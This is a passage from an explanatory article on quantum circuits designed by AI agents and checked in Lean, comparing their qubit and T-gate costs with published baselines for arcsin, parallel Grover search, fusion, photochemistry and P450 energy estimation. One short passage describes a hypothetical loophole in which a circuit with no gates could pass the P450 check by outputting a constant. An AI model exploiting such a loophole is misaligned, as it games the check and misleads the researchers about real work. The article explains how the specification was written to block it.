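The intervals get narrower towards 1, with widths roughly proportional to their distance from it. Close to 1, arcsin |*y*| is approximately π/2 − √(2(1 − |*y*|)). Halving both an interval's distance from 1 and its width gives a piece of this curve with the same shape, only smaller, so a quadratic can fit every interval well. The inputs are 2⁻²³ apart, so the intervals do not have to shrink indefinitely, and the circuit treats |*y*| = 1 as a special case.

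Finding the interval takes few gates because the circuit only has to count the zeros between the binary point and the first 1 in 1 − |*y*|. When |*y*| is 0.75, the difference is 0.25, or 0.01 in binary, which has one such zero. When |*y*| is 0.999, there are nine. Shifting the digits left by that number of places then gives the position within the interval.

Much of the design is meant to keep the number of qubits down. Fifty of the 100 qubits hold the input and the output, which leaves 50 ancillas for everything else. The circuit adds the 19 high bits of *A* to the output and erases them before it computes all of *B* and *C*, so the later coefficients can reuse their qubits. The nine-bit interval number takes up only two extra ancillas, because qubits that already hold parts of the input can store the other seven bits.

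A single 35-bit multiplication in the baseline counts as 8,376 T gates. The entire new circuit has fewer than half as many.

### From tested circuits to a proved one

To find this design, the agents first searched only among kickmix circuits, which an ordinary computer can test in seconds. They then continued the search in Lean, starting from their best circuit.

| Point in the search | Qubits | T gates | Cost | Reduction from the baseline |
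|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the kickmix search | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217 times |
| Lean search, still within kickmix | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260 times |
| Lean search, outside kickmix | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292 times |

Most of the reduction therefore came from a search that needed no proofs. The paper's results section also attributes the middle row's circuit to the kickmix stage, but according to the appendix, the agents found it while working in Lean. It could still be translated into kickmix. Either way, only the last 11% of the reduction depended on gates that the fast tests cannot handle.

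Those savings came from the table lookup. Each bit of a coefficient is a fixed function of the interval number, whose bits are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Any such function can be written as a sum of products, for example

*s*₁*s*₄ ⊕ *s*₂*s*₃*s*₇ ⊕ *s*₅,

where ⊕ is addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The kickmix circuit first builds a few products that many coefficient bits share. It then assembles each bit, using an AND worth four T gates for every further product it needs.

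The final circuit replaces most of this work with 41 "inner-product" blocks that each add up several products at once. A block puts the coefficient qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then shifts the relative phase of the two branches by an amount that depends on the products. The branches then interfere, which leaves the qubit at the right value.

Computing *ab* ⊕ *cd* shows how combining products saves T gates. Gidney's AND uses four T gates, which are 45-degree rotations, and one of them acts on the target qubit alone. Applying the rotations for both products to the same target takes eight T gates, but the two that act on the target alone combine into a Clifford gate, which leaves six. If exactly one product is 1, the branches end up 180 degrees apart and the qubit becomes 1. If both are 1, the branches turn a full circle relative to each other and the qubit correctly becomes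 0, but the state picks up a minus sign. The circuit later removes these signs without T gates.

A block for *r* products uses 2*r* + 2 T gates, while separate ANDs would use 4*r*. For seven products, the most any block in the circuit handles, that is 16 T gates instead of 28. The 41 blocks handle 256 products with 594 T gates, compared with 1,024 for separate ANDs. They also write directly into the coefficient qubits and need no scratch space, which lets the circuit postpone more of *B* and *C* until after it has cleared *A*. Altogether, the T-gate count for the lookup and the addition that follows it fell from 1,348 to 894.

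Kickmix rules out these blocks because the coefficient qubit stays in a superposition while the T gates act on it. A simulator that stores one string of bits can't represent that superposition.

### Grover search

The other general-purpose result is about parallel search. Suppose one item in a list of *N* is marked, and the only way to check an item is to query an oracle. An ordinary computer needs about *N*/2 queries on average, while Grover's algorithm needs a number proportional to √*N*.

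A list of four items is enough to see it work. The algorithm starts with an amplitude of ½ on every item.

1. It queries the oracle on the superposition, which flips the sign of the marked item. If the third is marked, the amplitudes are now ½, ½, −½, ½.
2. It reflects every amplitude about the average, which is ¼. An amplitude of ½ becomes 0, and −½ becomes 1.

A measurement now gives the third item with certainty, after one query. On longer lists each repetition moves only a little amplitude to the marked item. The state behaves like an arrow that starts almost flat and turns upwards by the same small angle every time, and the probability of finding a marked item is the square of the sine of the arrow's angle. With *k* marked items among *N*, the arrow turns by about 2√(*k*/*N*) radians per query, so it points straight up after about

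(π/4)√(*N*/*k*)

queries. For one marked item in a list of 1,048,576, that is 804.

The last part of the turn adds little, because the sine flattens near 90 degrees. In the 1990s, Boyer, Brassard, Høyer and Tapp showed that it takes fewer queries on average to stop at about 67 degrees, measure, and start again if the result is wrong. Each attempt then takes about 597 queries and succeeds 84.5% of the time.

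The algorithm in *Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification* (Fang and Heunen, 2026) avoids starting again. It turns the arrow to 45 degrees, where half the probability is on the marked item, and then makes a series of weak measurements. Each has a small chance of revealing the marked item. If it doesn't, it disturbs the state only slightly, and the next step turns the arrow back to 45 degrees. In the same list of about a million, the search takes 402 queries to reach 45 degrees. Each weak measurement then succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 256, so the search takes another 256 queries on average.

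| Method | Expected queries, one marked item in 1,048,576 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | about 524,000 |
| Grover's algorithm, full turn | 804 |
| Stopping early and restarting | 707 |
| Weak measurements | 658 |

Theorems from the 1990s rule out anything that grows more slowly than √*N*, so designers can only reduce the multiple.

### Rounds of parallel queries

In the version Shirobokov and colleagues gave the agents, an algorithm knows how many items are marked and can make up to *m* queries per round. Its cost is the expected number of rounds.

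The researchers compared the algorithms on two tasks, finding any one marked item and finding all of them, in the limit of very long lists. For each task, they let *m* and *k* each range over the powers of two from 1 to 1,024, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 settings. Lean certifies an upper bound on the multiple of √*N* for each setting, valid for every list above some length.

| Task | Settings with a gain | Settings with a tie | Largest gain |
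|---|---|---|---|
| Find any marked item | 100 | 21 | 1.22 times |
| Find all marked items | 110 | 11 | 2.57 times |

The ties are on the edges of the grid. Fang and Heunen had already treated the problem of finding any item with one query per round. When there is one marked item, a method by Zalka extends their result to parallel queries by dividing the list into *m* blocks and searching them all at once. Since each block has *N*/*m* items, 1,024 parallel queries reduce the number of rounds by a factor of √1,024, or 32. The researchers combined the two methods themselves to get the strongest baseline for this edge, and the agents' algorithms match it exactly.

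### Finding any marked item

Dividing the list works poorly when several items are marked, because the number in each block is unknown. The arrow turns faster in a block with two marked items than in a block with one, so no single stopping time suits every block. The best published alternative, by Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, runs *m* separate searches of the whole list and stops them together. It needs between 0.942 and 0.997 times (π/4)√(*N*/(*mk*)) rounds, and this multiplier rises as *m* grows.

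The agents' algorithm combines the *m* searches into one by treating the *m* queried items as a single entry. The entry's sign flips once for each marked item in it, so the sign is negative exactly when the entry contains an odd number of marked items. In a long list, nearly all negative entries contain just one marked item, and negative entries make up a fraction *mk*/*N* of the total. The algorithm can then apply weak measurements to the combined entries, as if it were searching an ordinary list with that fraction marked.

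This lowers the multiple to 0.818 in every setting. The gain over the baseline is a factor of 1.15 with two queries per round and 1.22 with 1,024 queries.

### Finding all of them

The agents found several designs for the second task, each best in a different part of the grid. Some combine published methods in new ways. In one of these, each query register runs its own search with weak measurements. When a register finds an item, only that register restarts, and the others keep their progress. Once an algorithm has found an item, it can cancel the oracle's mark on it without another query.

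Shirobokov and colleagues consider one design the strongest. It searches over sets of candidates and works when there are at least as many parallel queries as marked items. The algorithm starts in an equal superposition of all sets of *m* items, and one round queries every member of a set at once. A set's sign flips if the set contains an odd number of marked items that the algorithm hasn't yet found.

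Take a list of six items, two of them marked, with two queries per round. There are 15 possible pairs:

| Marked items in the pair | Number of pairs | Sign after a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | + |
| 1 | 8 | − |
| 2 | 1 | + |

The one pair that the algorithm needs has the same sign as the six useless ones, so between rounds the algorithm applies a second operation based on which sets are neighbours, meaning that they differ in a single item. Mathematicians call this network of sets a Johnson graph. The pair with both marked items has only neighbours with one marked item, while a pair with none also has neighbours with none, so the two kinds of pair respond differently. Alternating the two operations moves amplitude from sets with no marked items to sets that contain all of them, in a single pass of fewer than √(*N*/*m*) rounds. The algorithm then stores the items it has found, measures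 how many there are, and repeats the search for any that are missing.

The paper reports the largest gain for this task as 1.41 times in its results section but 2.57 times in its appendix and discussion. The announcement also uses the larger figure. 凤凰网 correctly attributes it to one particular implementation of Grover's algorithm, since it is the best result from 121 settings.

The baseline is less firm here than for the first task. With at least two queries per round and two marked items, it is based on a 2004 algorithm by Grover and Radhakrishnan, who divided the list into blocks and cleared them one item at a time. Their theorem doesn't specify the multiple for the final clean-up, so Shirobokov and colleagues had to devise a concrete schedule to get a number. The gains in those 100 settings are therefore relative to their own completion of the old algorithm, and a better completion would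 reduce the gains.

The old and new algorithms also differ in the hardware they need. In both of the parallel baselines for several marked items, the *m* registers never interact, so each could be on its own quantum computer. The joint search and the walk over sets need all the registers in one machine. The rules allow this, but part of the gain comes from a resource that the earlier algorithms did not use.

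### Why the ratios cannot be compared

| | Arcsin | Parallel search |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of cost | Logical qubits × T gates | Rounds of oracle queries |
| Extra qubits | Raise the cost | Free |
| T gates outside the oracle | Raise the cost | Free |
| Random measurement outcomes | Worst case | Average |
| Size of the problem | 25-bit numbers | Limit of very long lists |
| Published ratio | One task | Best of 121 settings |

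The uncounted resources can be large. For a list of 1,048,576 items with 1,024 marked and 1,024 queries per round, the walk over sets would use 20,480 qubits for the items it is querying, 1,024 for their flags and another 20,480 to store the items it has found. The storage alone would nearly double *Q*·*T*, and the operation between rounds would add T gates that the search specification does not count. Converting the 2.57 into a reduction in *Q*·*T* requires choosing an actual oracle and counting its gates.

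If the oracle takes up nearly all the running time, as the specification assumes, then fewer rounds mean a proportionally shorter run. In that case, "speedup" fairly describes the search result, though not the arcsin routine's figure of 290.

The two problems also left different amounts of room for improvement. Because of known lower bounds, search algorithms can improve only the constant factor multiplying √*N*, which people had been reducing since the 1990s. No comparable bound limited the arcsin circuit, and its 2018 design contained 30 long multiplications that a table could replace.

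## The fusion and photochemistry simulations

The fusion and photochemistry circuits carry out whole calculations, and each uses thousands of logical qubits. As with arcsin, their cost is *Q*·*T*. Nearly all the T gates are in the walk step, which the circuit repeats hundreds of thousands or millions of times. To a good approximation,

T gates = walk steps × T gates per step

walk steps = λ*t*

where *t* is the simulated time and λ is the sum of the absolute weights in the formula for the system's energy, *H*. Physicists often measure the energies of atoms in hartrees (pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom takes half a hartree) and time in atomic units of about 1/41 of a femtosecond. In these units λ*t* is a plain number. A designer can therefore save T gates by lowering λ or by simplifying the step.

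### Block encoding

The circuit has to imitate the time evolution e^(−i*Ht*). It cannot apply *H* directly, because gates keep total probability at 1 and *H* generally does not. Designers instead write *H* as a weighted sum of operations that a circuit can apply, and use ancillas to combine them. *Hamiltonian Simulation by Qubitization* (Low and Chuang, 2016) built a simulation method on this idea, and both baselines and both new circuits use it.

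A single qubit is enough to show how it works. Suppose that

*H* = 3*Z* + *X*

where *Z* flips the sign of |1⟩ and *X* swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. The weights are 3 and 1, so λ = 4. The circuit adds one ancilla and does three things:

1. It rotates the ancilla from |0⟩ to (√3/2)|0⟩ + ½|1⟩. The squares of these amplitudes, ¾ and ¼, are the weights divided by λ.
2. It applies *Z* to the system if the ancilla is 0, and *X* if the ancilla is 1.
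3. It reverses the rotation from step 1.

If the system starts in |0⟩, the part of the final state with the ancilla back at 0 is ¾|0⟩ + ¼|1⟩. Applying *H* to |0⟩ would give 3|0⟩ + |1⟩, which is four times as large. The circuit therefore applies *H*/λ, but only in the part of the state where the ancilla is 0. Designers call such a circuit a block encoding of *H*.

The other part, where the ancilla is 1, has 37.5% of the probability. To make use of it, the walk step ends with a reflection, which flips the sign of every state whose ancilla is not 0. The complete step rotates a state with a definite energy *E* by the angle whose cosine is *E*/λ. The energies in the example are √10 and −√10, about ±3.16, so the angles are 38 and 142 degrees.

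The simulation needs a phase of *Et* instead of these angles. The circuit converts the angles into the right phases with quantum signal processing, which rotates another ancilla by chosen amounts between walk steps.

The angles also explain why the number of steps is close to λ*t*. For energies near zero, one more hartree changes the angle of a walk step by 1/λ radians, but must change the final phase by *t* radians. That takes λ*t* steps, or about 40 in the example if *t* is 10. Berry, Childs and Kothari (2015), in *Hamiltonian simulation with nearly optimal dependence on all parameters*, proved that the amount of computation a general simulation method needs must grow at least in proportion to the simulated time multiplied by a measure of the size of *H*.

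λ itself depends on how the designer writes *H*. Someone who wrote the same energy as 5*Z* − 2*Z* + *X* would have λ = 8 and need twice as many steps. There is a lower limit, because no part of a reversible operation can lengthen a state. λ must be at least as large as the largest energy, positive or negative, of any state that the encoding covers. In the example that is 3.16. The qubits in a simulation of electrons can also hold states that real electrons can never be in, and some of these have enormous energies. A standard block encoding covers them too.

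### The fusion baseline

Fusion produces alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons. The fuel ignites only if these fast particles leave enough of their energy in it. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Google unleash new possibilities in quantum computing*, calculations of stopping power, the rate at which particles lose energy as they travel through a material, use tens to hundreds of millions of processor hours a year on some of the US nuclear security agency's largest supercomputers. Even so, they usually replace the forces between individual electrons with an average.

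*Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) describes how a quantum computer could avoid that approximation. The paper's circuit is the baseline for the fusion result. The simulated system is a cube of dense hydrogen about 0.7 nanometres wide, with 216 fixed protons and 218 electrons. One alpha particle moves through it at about 3% of the speed of light.

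At the end of a run, the machine measures the alpha particle's kinetic energy. Each measurement is somewhat random, so the full calculation needs 500 runs, spread over simulated times from 1 to 10 atomic units. The rate at which the average energy falls gives the stopping power. Shirobokov and colleagues report the average number of gates per run, since that reflects the size of the circuit a machine has to execute without interruption better than the total does. The longest runs need almost twice as many gates as the average.

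The baseline cost follows from three numbers in the earlier study: λ = 1,744,784 hartrees, 24,980 Toffoli gates per walk step and 5,650 logical qubits.

- **Walk steps.** The average simulated time is 5.5 atomic units, so λ*t* is 9.60 million. The full formula has a second term that depends on the permitted error, but it adds fewer than a thousand steps.
- **T gates per step.** At four T gates per Toffoli gate, each step has 99,920.
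- **T gates.** Multiplying the two gives 9.59 × 10¹¹.
- **Spacetime cost.** Multiplying by 5,650 qubits gives 5.42 × 10¹⁵.

| | Baseline | New circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ (hartrees) | 1,744,784 | 135,600 | 12.9 times lower |
| Walk steps | 9.60 million | 747,000 | 12.8 times fewer |
| T gates per step | 99,920 | 141,500 | 1.42 times more |
| T gates | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 times fewer |
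| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30 times fewer |
| Qubits × T gates | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times lower |

The headline figure is 12.8 ÷ 1.42 × 1.30, which is 11.8 before rounding. Almost all of it comes from the lower λ. The total for all 500 runs falls from 2.71 × 10¹⁸ to 2.29 × 10¹⁷.

The baseline is much lower than the totals printed in the 2023 preprint. Rubin and colleagues listed a total of 1.992 × 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates for the 500 runs. Shirobokov and colleagues put the study's parameters into its formula and got 1.20 × 10¹⁴, about 1,660 times fewer. The preprint's version of the formula has an extra factor of two, which explains only a small part of the difference. The reduction would have been almost 20,000-fold if the printed total had been the baseline.

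The preprint also estimated the gate count for a product formula, a method that alternates short periods of motion with short periods of interaction. This method's total was 1.40 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates, and in 2023 it looked like the option that needed fewer gates. The new circuit needs about 150 times fewer than that, so the published figure of 11.8 is conservative by comparison. However, the researchers did not update the fusion baseline with circuit techniques from after the original study, although they did so for photochemistry.

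### How the electrons' positions lower λ

The baseline circuit describes each electron by its momentum. When two particles interact, one passes momentum to the other, and *H* has a separate term for every amount they could exchange. For each pair, the weights of these terms add to 22.53 hartrees. The system has 47,088 electron-proton pairs and 23,653 electron-electron pairs, which together contribute 1.59 million hartrees, or 91% of λ.

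Rubin and colleagues found that most of the gates in a walk step move the chosen electrons into working registers and back. They doubted that anyone could improve this part while keeping the same representation. The agents instead changed the representation. In every walk step of their circuit, a quantum Fourier transform converts the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid, and a second converts them back. On the grid, the energy of two interacting particles depends only on the distance between them.

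The conversion alone halves each pair's contribution, to 11.3 hartrees, but the extra gates in the step cancel that gain. The large saving comes from the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents two electrons with the same spin from being in the same place. Electrons have two possible spin directions, so a grid point can hold at most two electrons.

Take a grid point near a proton, and let *v* be the energy that an electron has there. If *n* electrons are at the point, the energy is *nv*. A circuit that ignores exclusion has to allow for all 218 electrons being there at once, and each one adds its share to λ. The new circuit rewrites the energy as

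*nv* = *v* − *v*(1 − *n*).

The first *v* is a constant that changes the phase of every state equally, so the circuit can leave it out. For the factor 1 − *n*, the circuit goes through the electrons in two branches of a superposition. Each electron at the point multiplies the amplitude by *i* in one branch and by −*i* in the other. The branches then interfere, which averages the two results.

| Electrons at the point, *n* | First branch | Second branch | Average | Correct value, 1 − *n* |
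|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | *i* | −*i* | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −*i* | *i* | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The average is right for up to two electrons at the point and wrong for three or more. It always stays between −1 and 1, so the point contributes *v* to λ only once, however many electrons the simulation has. The errors in the last two rows don't matter, because no permitted state has more than two electrons at one point. The agents proved this limit in Lean as part of the correctness proof. They could use the limit because the fusion specification covers only states that electrons can be in.

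Checking every electron against a grid point takes many gates, so the circuit does it only where the interaction is strong. Beyond about 0.6 bohr (a bohr is 0.053 nanometres, roughly the radius of a hydrogen atom), the potential is below 1.4 hartrees and the checks would use more gates than they save. The circuit therefore splits the interaction at 1.4 hartrees, treating the strong short-range part with the two branches and adding up the weak long-range part pair by pair. Each pair now contributes 0.74 hartrees, about 30 times less than in the baseline, and all 70,741 pairs together contribute about 52,000 hartrees.

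### Storing the total momentum

Protons rarely sit on grid points. To apply the attraction between a proton and the electrons, the circuit shifts all the electrons until the proton is on a grid point, then shifts them back. In terms of momentum, moving one electron by a distance *R* multiplies its amplitude by a phase proportional to *R* times its momentum. The phases for all 218 electrons combine into one phase that depends only on their total momentum, so the circuit needs only that total to make the shift.

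Earlier versions of the circuit computed this sum for every shift and cleared it afterward. They added up 218 momenta four times per walk step, which took about a fifth of the step's T gates. The final version carries the sum over from one walk step to the next, so it adds up the momenta only twice per step. This cut the T gates per step by 10%.

The register that holds the sum has 42 qubits, 14 for each of the three directions. Each coordinate of an electron's momentum is at most 31 in magnitude, so the sum for one direction can reach 6,758, which takes 13 bits plus a sign bit. The register adds about 1% to the circuit's qubits but cuts its T gates by 10%, so it lowers cost when cost is measured as qubits times T gates.

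The agents had much less room to save qubits than T gates. Of the 5,650 qubits in the baseline, 3,948 hold the momenta of the electrons and the alpha particle, and the specification fixes this number. The other 1,702 are ancillas, which the new circuit cut to 390. Even a circuit with no ancillas would have reduced the qubit count by only a factor of 1.43.

### The photochemistry baseline

Chemists usually calculate a molecule's behaviour by holding the nuclei still while they work out what the electrons do. This Born–Oppenheimer approximation works because even the lightest nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, but it can break down after a molecule absorbs light. Kassal and colleagues (2008) argued in *Polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the simulation of chemical dynamics* that a quantum computer should simulate nuclei and electrons together in such cases. They found that this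 would also take less computation than the approximation for reactions with more than about four atoms.

The molecule in the Gemini 4 project has the formula C₂₃H₂₀N₃O. It resembles molecules that chemists have proposed for solar energy devices, in which light makes an electron move and protons follow. Each of its 47 nuclei and 187 electrons has three coordinates, and each coordinate takes 8 qubits, for a total of 5,616. The circuit has to simulate one femtosecond, or 41.34 atomic units, with an error of at most 0.01.

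Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues published the baseline circuit in *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (February 2026). For a smaller reaction, between ammonia and boron trifluoride, the circuit needed less than a tenth of the Toffoli gates of the best earlier estimate. For C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, the estimate was 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates on 6,198 logical qubits. At four T gates per Toffoli gate, the spacetime cost is 6.77 × 10¹⁵.

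Shirobokov and colleagues lowered this figure before comparing their result with it. In August, Pocrnic and Motlagh (2026) had shown in *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* that the usual estimate of the number of walk steps was too high by a factor of about *e*/2, or 1.36. The walk step stays the same, but a sharper calculation proves that fewer are needed. For this molecule, the number of steps falls from 12,136,779 to 8,930,416, and the baseline cost to 4.98 × 10¹⁵. Pocrnic and Motlagh consider the new estimate so close to the best possible that further improvements would make no practical difference.

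| | Published in February | Updated baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk steps | 12.1 million | 8.93 million | 3.33 million |
| T gates per step | 90,000 | 90,000 | 30,192 |
| T gates | 1.09 × 10¹² | 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 1.00 × 10¹¹ |
| Logical qubits | 6,198 | 6,198 | 6,033 |
| Qubits × T gates | 6.77 × 10¹⁵ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| Reduction achieved by the new circuit | 11.2 times | 8.22 times | |

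The 8.22-fold reduction is the product of 2.68 times fewer steps, 2.98 times fewer T gates per step and 1.03 times fewer qubits. The number of qubits could hardly fall, because 5,616 of them hold the particles' coordinates.

The baseline also had a looser accuracy requirement, because its error bound left out the error from ancillas that fail to return to 0. Including that error raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.041. This difference has little effect on the number of Toffoli gates. Pocrnic and colleagues calculated that making their simulation a billion times more accurate would increase that number by only about half.

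### Three changes within the walk step

| Part of the walk step | T gates in the baseline | T gates in the new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the coordinates of the chosen particles | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Computing 1/*r* | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 774 |

Each walk step acts on a superposition of all the pairs of particles, but it contains only one interaction circuit. The baseline swaps the coordinates of the chosen pair into the place where that circuit acts, then swaps them back. The new circuit copies them into ancillas. A copy is enough because computing the electrostatic energy requires the coordinates but doesn't change them. Swapping back takes as many gates as swapping in, but the machine can erase the copies by measurement, which takes only 908 T gates compared with 24,194 to make them.

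**Computing 1/*r* by sampling.** The electrostatic energy of two charges is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the distance between them. A circuit can easily compute *r*² from the coordinates, but computing 1/*r* from *r*² takes more work.

The baseline uses a superposition of the whole numbers *m* from 0 to *M* − 1. Branches in which *m* is less than *M*/*r* get a plus sign, and the rest get alternating signs, which cancel. With *M* = 16 and *r* = 4, only the four branches from 0 to 3 contribute, which gives 4/16, or ¼, the required 1/*r*. To sort the branches, the circuit has to multiply *m*² by *r*², which uses most of the gates.

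The new circuit needs no such multiplication. It divides the possible values of *r*² into intervals and stores four numbers for each one. It then takes these steps:

1. It finds the interval that contains *r*² and works out how far along the interval *r*² lies, as a fraction *x* between 0 and 1.
2. It compares *x* with three registers, each in an even superposition of fractions between 0 and 1, and counts how many of the three are smaller.
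3. It uses the count, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, to pick one of the four stored numbers.

The average over the branches is a cubic polynomial in *x*, and with suitable stored numbers it closely approximates 1/*r*. Suppose an interval runs from *r*² = 16 to 32 and its stored numbers are 0.250, 0.208, 0.192 and 0.177. If *r*² is 24, *x* is ½, and the counts 0 to 3 have weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The average is 0.203, while 1/√24 is 0.204. The actual circuit stores 512 numbers, which allows narrower intervals and smaller errors.

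A carbon nucleus has six units of charge and attracts an electron six times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus does. The baseline prepares a superposition with these unequal weights, using a method that works for any weights. The new circuit instead splits the charges into single units. It prepares an even superposition with six branches for each carbon nucleus, seven for each nitrogen, eight for the oxygen and one for each hydrogen, and every branch applies the attraction of one unit of charge. Others had already proposed this for nuclear charges, and the agents extended it to all the weights in the energy formula.

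### The size of the simulation box

The number of walk steps fell because λ fell from 216,000 to 80,450 hartrees. The circuit could not use Pauli exclusion to lower λ, since the photochemistry specification also covers states that electrons can't be in. Shirobokov and colleagues attribute the new value to the width of the simulated box and a shift of the potentials.

A shift adds a constant to the energy, which has no measurable effect. If an interaction ranges from 0 to some maximum, subtracting half the maximum centers the range on zero and halves the interaction's contribution to λ. The baseline already uses one such shift.

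The width matters because every coordinate has 8 bits, so the grid always has 256 points in each direction, and a wider box puts them further apart. Two particles can come no closer than one grid spacing, so a wider spacing lowers the largest interaction energy in the simulation. It also lowers the largest kinetic energy. In two other reactions, the grid spacing matters more than the number of particles. Ethene reacting with oxygen involves 40 particles and ethene reacting with ozone involves 49, but Pocrnic and colleagues estimated that the oxygen reaction needs almost nine times as many Toffoli gates, because it takes place at a high temperature and requires a much finer grid.

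The new specification sets the width at 44 ångströms, which is 83.15 bohr. The formula Pocrnic and colleagues give for λ reproduces their published value at 44 bohr, but not at 44 ångströms.

| Box width | Interactions | Kinetic energy | λ (hartrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 bohr, baseline formula | 169,100 | 46,900 | 216,000 |
| 44 ångströms, baseline formula | 89,500 | 13,100 | 102,600 |
| 44 ångströms, new circuit | | | 80,450 |

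The published estimate therefore appears to describe a box about half as wide, with a grid about twice as fine. If so, the wider box accounts for a factor of 2.1 in the number of walk steps, and the circuit accounts for only the remaining 1.3. On the new circuit's grid, the baseline would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ T gates, and the reduction would be 3.9-fold instead of 8.22-fold. The threefold saving in T gates per step does not depend on the width of the box.

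### Rotations that nobody has computed

Nobody has calculated the angles of the 3,326,848 ancilla rotations that convert walk steps into the right phases in the new photochemistry circuit. The Lean proof shows that suitable angles exist without finding them, as mathematical proofs often do. For example, *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 is −1 when *x* is 1 and 29 when *x* is 2, so it must be 0 for some *x* between 1 and 2, even if nobody works out where.

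The T gates in these rotations are harder to count than the rest because the circuit has to approximate each rotation with a sequence of Clifford and T gates, and the right sequence depends on the unknown angle. The proof uses a finite table of sequences. It shows that for any angles, some selection from the table keeps the total error within the limit, and it bounds the number of T gates in that selection. Lean can therefore certify the T count without a list of the gates.

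The baseline is missing the angles too. The missing angles have little effect on the comparison because the rotations account for only 76 of the 30,192 T gates in each new walk step. Even if the rotation sequences were ten times as long, the total per step would rise by about 2%.

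## The cytochrome P450 calculation

The cytochrome P450 circuit estimates the energies of Compound I, the short-lived form of the enzyme that attacks a drug molecule, whereas the fusion and photochemistry circuits simulate how particles move. Compound I's three important low-energy states, the doublet, quartet and sextet, are close in energy and differ mainly in how many electron spins point the same way. The order of their energies affects how the enzyme reacts, but common approximations give different orders.

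Small errors matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Langkabel, Tarocco and colleagues (2026) note in *exa-dmrg* that an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole (about 2.2 millihartrees) in a reaction's energy barrier changes the rate at body temperature tenfold. The new circuit may have a root-mean-square error of at most 1 millihartree.

The model comes from *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450 on today's classical computers* (Goings, White and colleagues, 2022). It includes 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. Each orbital can hold two electrons of opposite spin, so it needs two qubits, one for each spin direction, to record whether an electron is there. Representing the electrons therefore takes 116 qubits.

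### Quantum phase estimation

If a system has a definite energy, repeating the walk step only shifts the phase of its state, by an angle that depends on the energy. Measuring the system alone cannot detect that phase. Quantum phase estimation applies the step a different number of times in each branch of a superposition, so that interference between the branches reveals the angle.

Suppose that each step turns the phase by 135 degrees and a three-qubit register will hold the answer:

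1. Hadamard gates put the register in an even superposition of the numbers 0 to 7.
2. In the branch where the register holds *j*, the circuit applies the step *j* times, which turns the phase by *j* × 135 degrees.
3. An inverse quantum Fourier transform compares this pattern with eight others, in which the phase grows by 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees from one branch to the next. The contributions add up for 135 degrees and cancel for the other seven.
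4. The machine measures the register and gets 3, which stands for 3 × 45 = 135 degrees.

If the angle lies between two multiples of 45 degrees, the result is most likely one of the two nearest. A fourth qubit would halve the spacing, but the circuit would then need up to 15 steps instead of 7. For a permitted error ε in the energy, the estimates for P450 use

walk steps = πλ/(2ε).

Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, lowered the number of steps by making the angle more sensitive to the energy. They wrote the energy formula as a constant plus a sum of squares. Squares are never negative, so the constant is a floor below which no energy can fall. Their walk step turns an energy *E* into the angle φ for which

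cos φ = (*E* − floor)/Λ − 1,

where Λ, the scale of the encoding, is 97.4 hartrees. An energy at the floor corresponds to 180 degrees, where the cosine is almost flat, so even a small change in energy shifts the angle noticeably. They put the lowest energy of Compound I about 5.7 hartrees above the floor. There, one more hartree shifts the angle by about 1.7 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees in the middle of the range. The effective λ is only 32.8 hartrees, which gives 51,510 steps for an error of 1 millihartree.

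Most of the earlier progress on this problem came from rewriting the energy formula, which the new specification rules out. According to *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization*, the 2022 estimate had a λ of 389 hartrees and needed 1,434 qubits and 7.8 billion Toffoli gates. If each Toffoli gate counts as four T gates, its *Q*·*T* was about 20 times that of the 2025 estimate.

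### Why the specification covers a range of energies

The 2025 estimate was for the lowest energy only. The new specification covers a range of 100 millihartrees, which stops a circuit with no gates from passing. The loophole lies in the rule for converting the measured number *y* into an energy:

energy = *A* + *B* |cos(π*y*/2ᵇ)|.

Here *b* is the number of qubits in the phase register, and *A* and *B* are constants that the agents choose along with the circuit. If *B* is 0, the answer is *A* whatever the machine measures. If only the lowest energy had been required, an agent could have set *A* to a good classical value and skipped the calculation.

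The range also includes the roughly 75-millihartree gap between the quartet and the sextet. For states above the range, the circuit only has to avoid estimates too far below the range's upper end. Covering the whole range takes little extra computation because its upper end is only slightly further from the floor than the lowest state is.

### How the baseline fell by half

Shirobokov and colleagues started from the 2025 estimate and revised it before comparing.

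| Version | Logical qubits | Walk steps | T gates per step | *Q*·*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | 1,150 | 51,510 | 38,140 | 2.26 × 10¹² |
| Extended to the range of energies | 1,150 | 51,948 | 38,140 | 2.28 × 10¹² |
| Corrected energies, shorter angles, phase register included | 1,052 | about 49,060 | about 38,200 | 1.97 × 10¹² |
| Later compilation methods | 481 | about 49,060 | 46,068 | 1.09 × 10¹² |
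| New circuit | 333 | 47,487 | 27,604 | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

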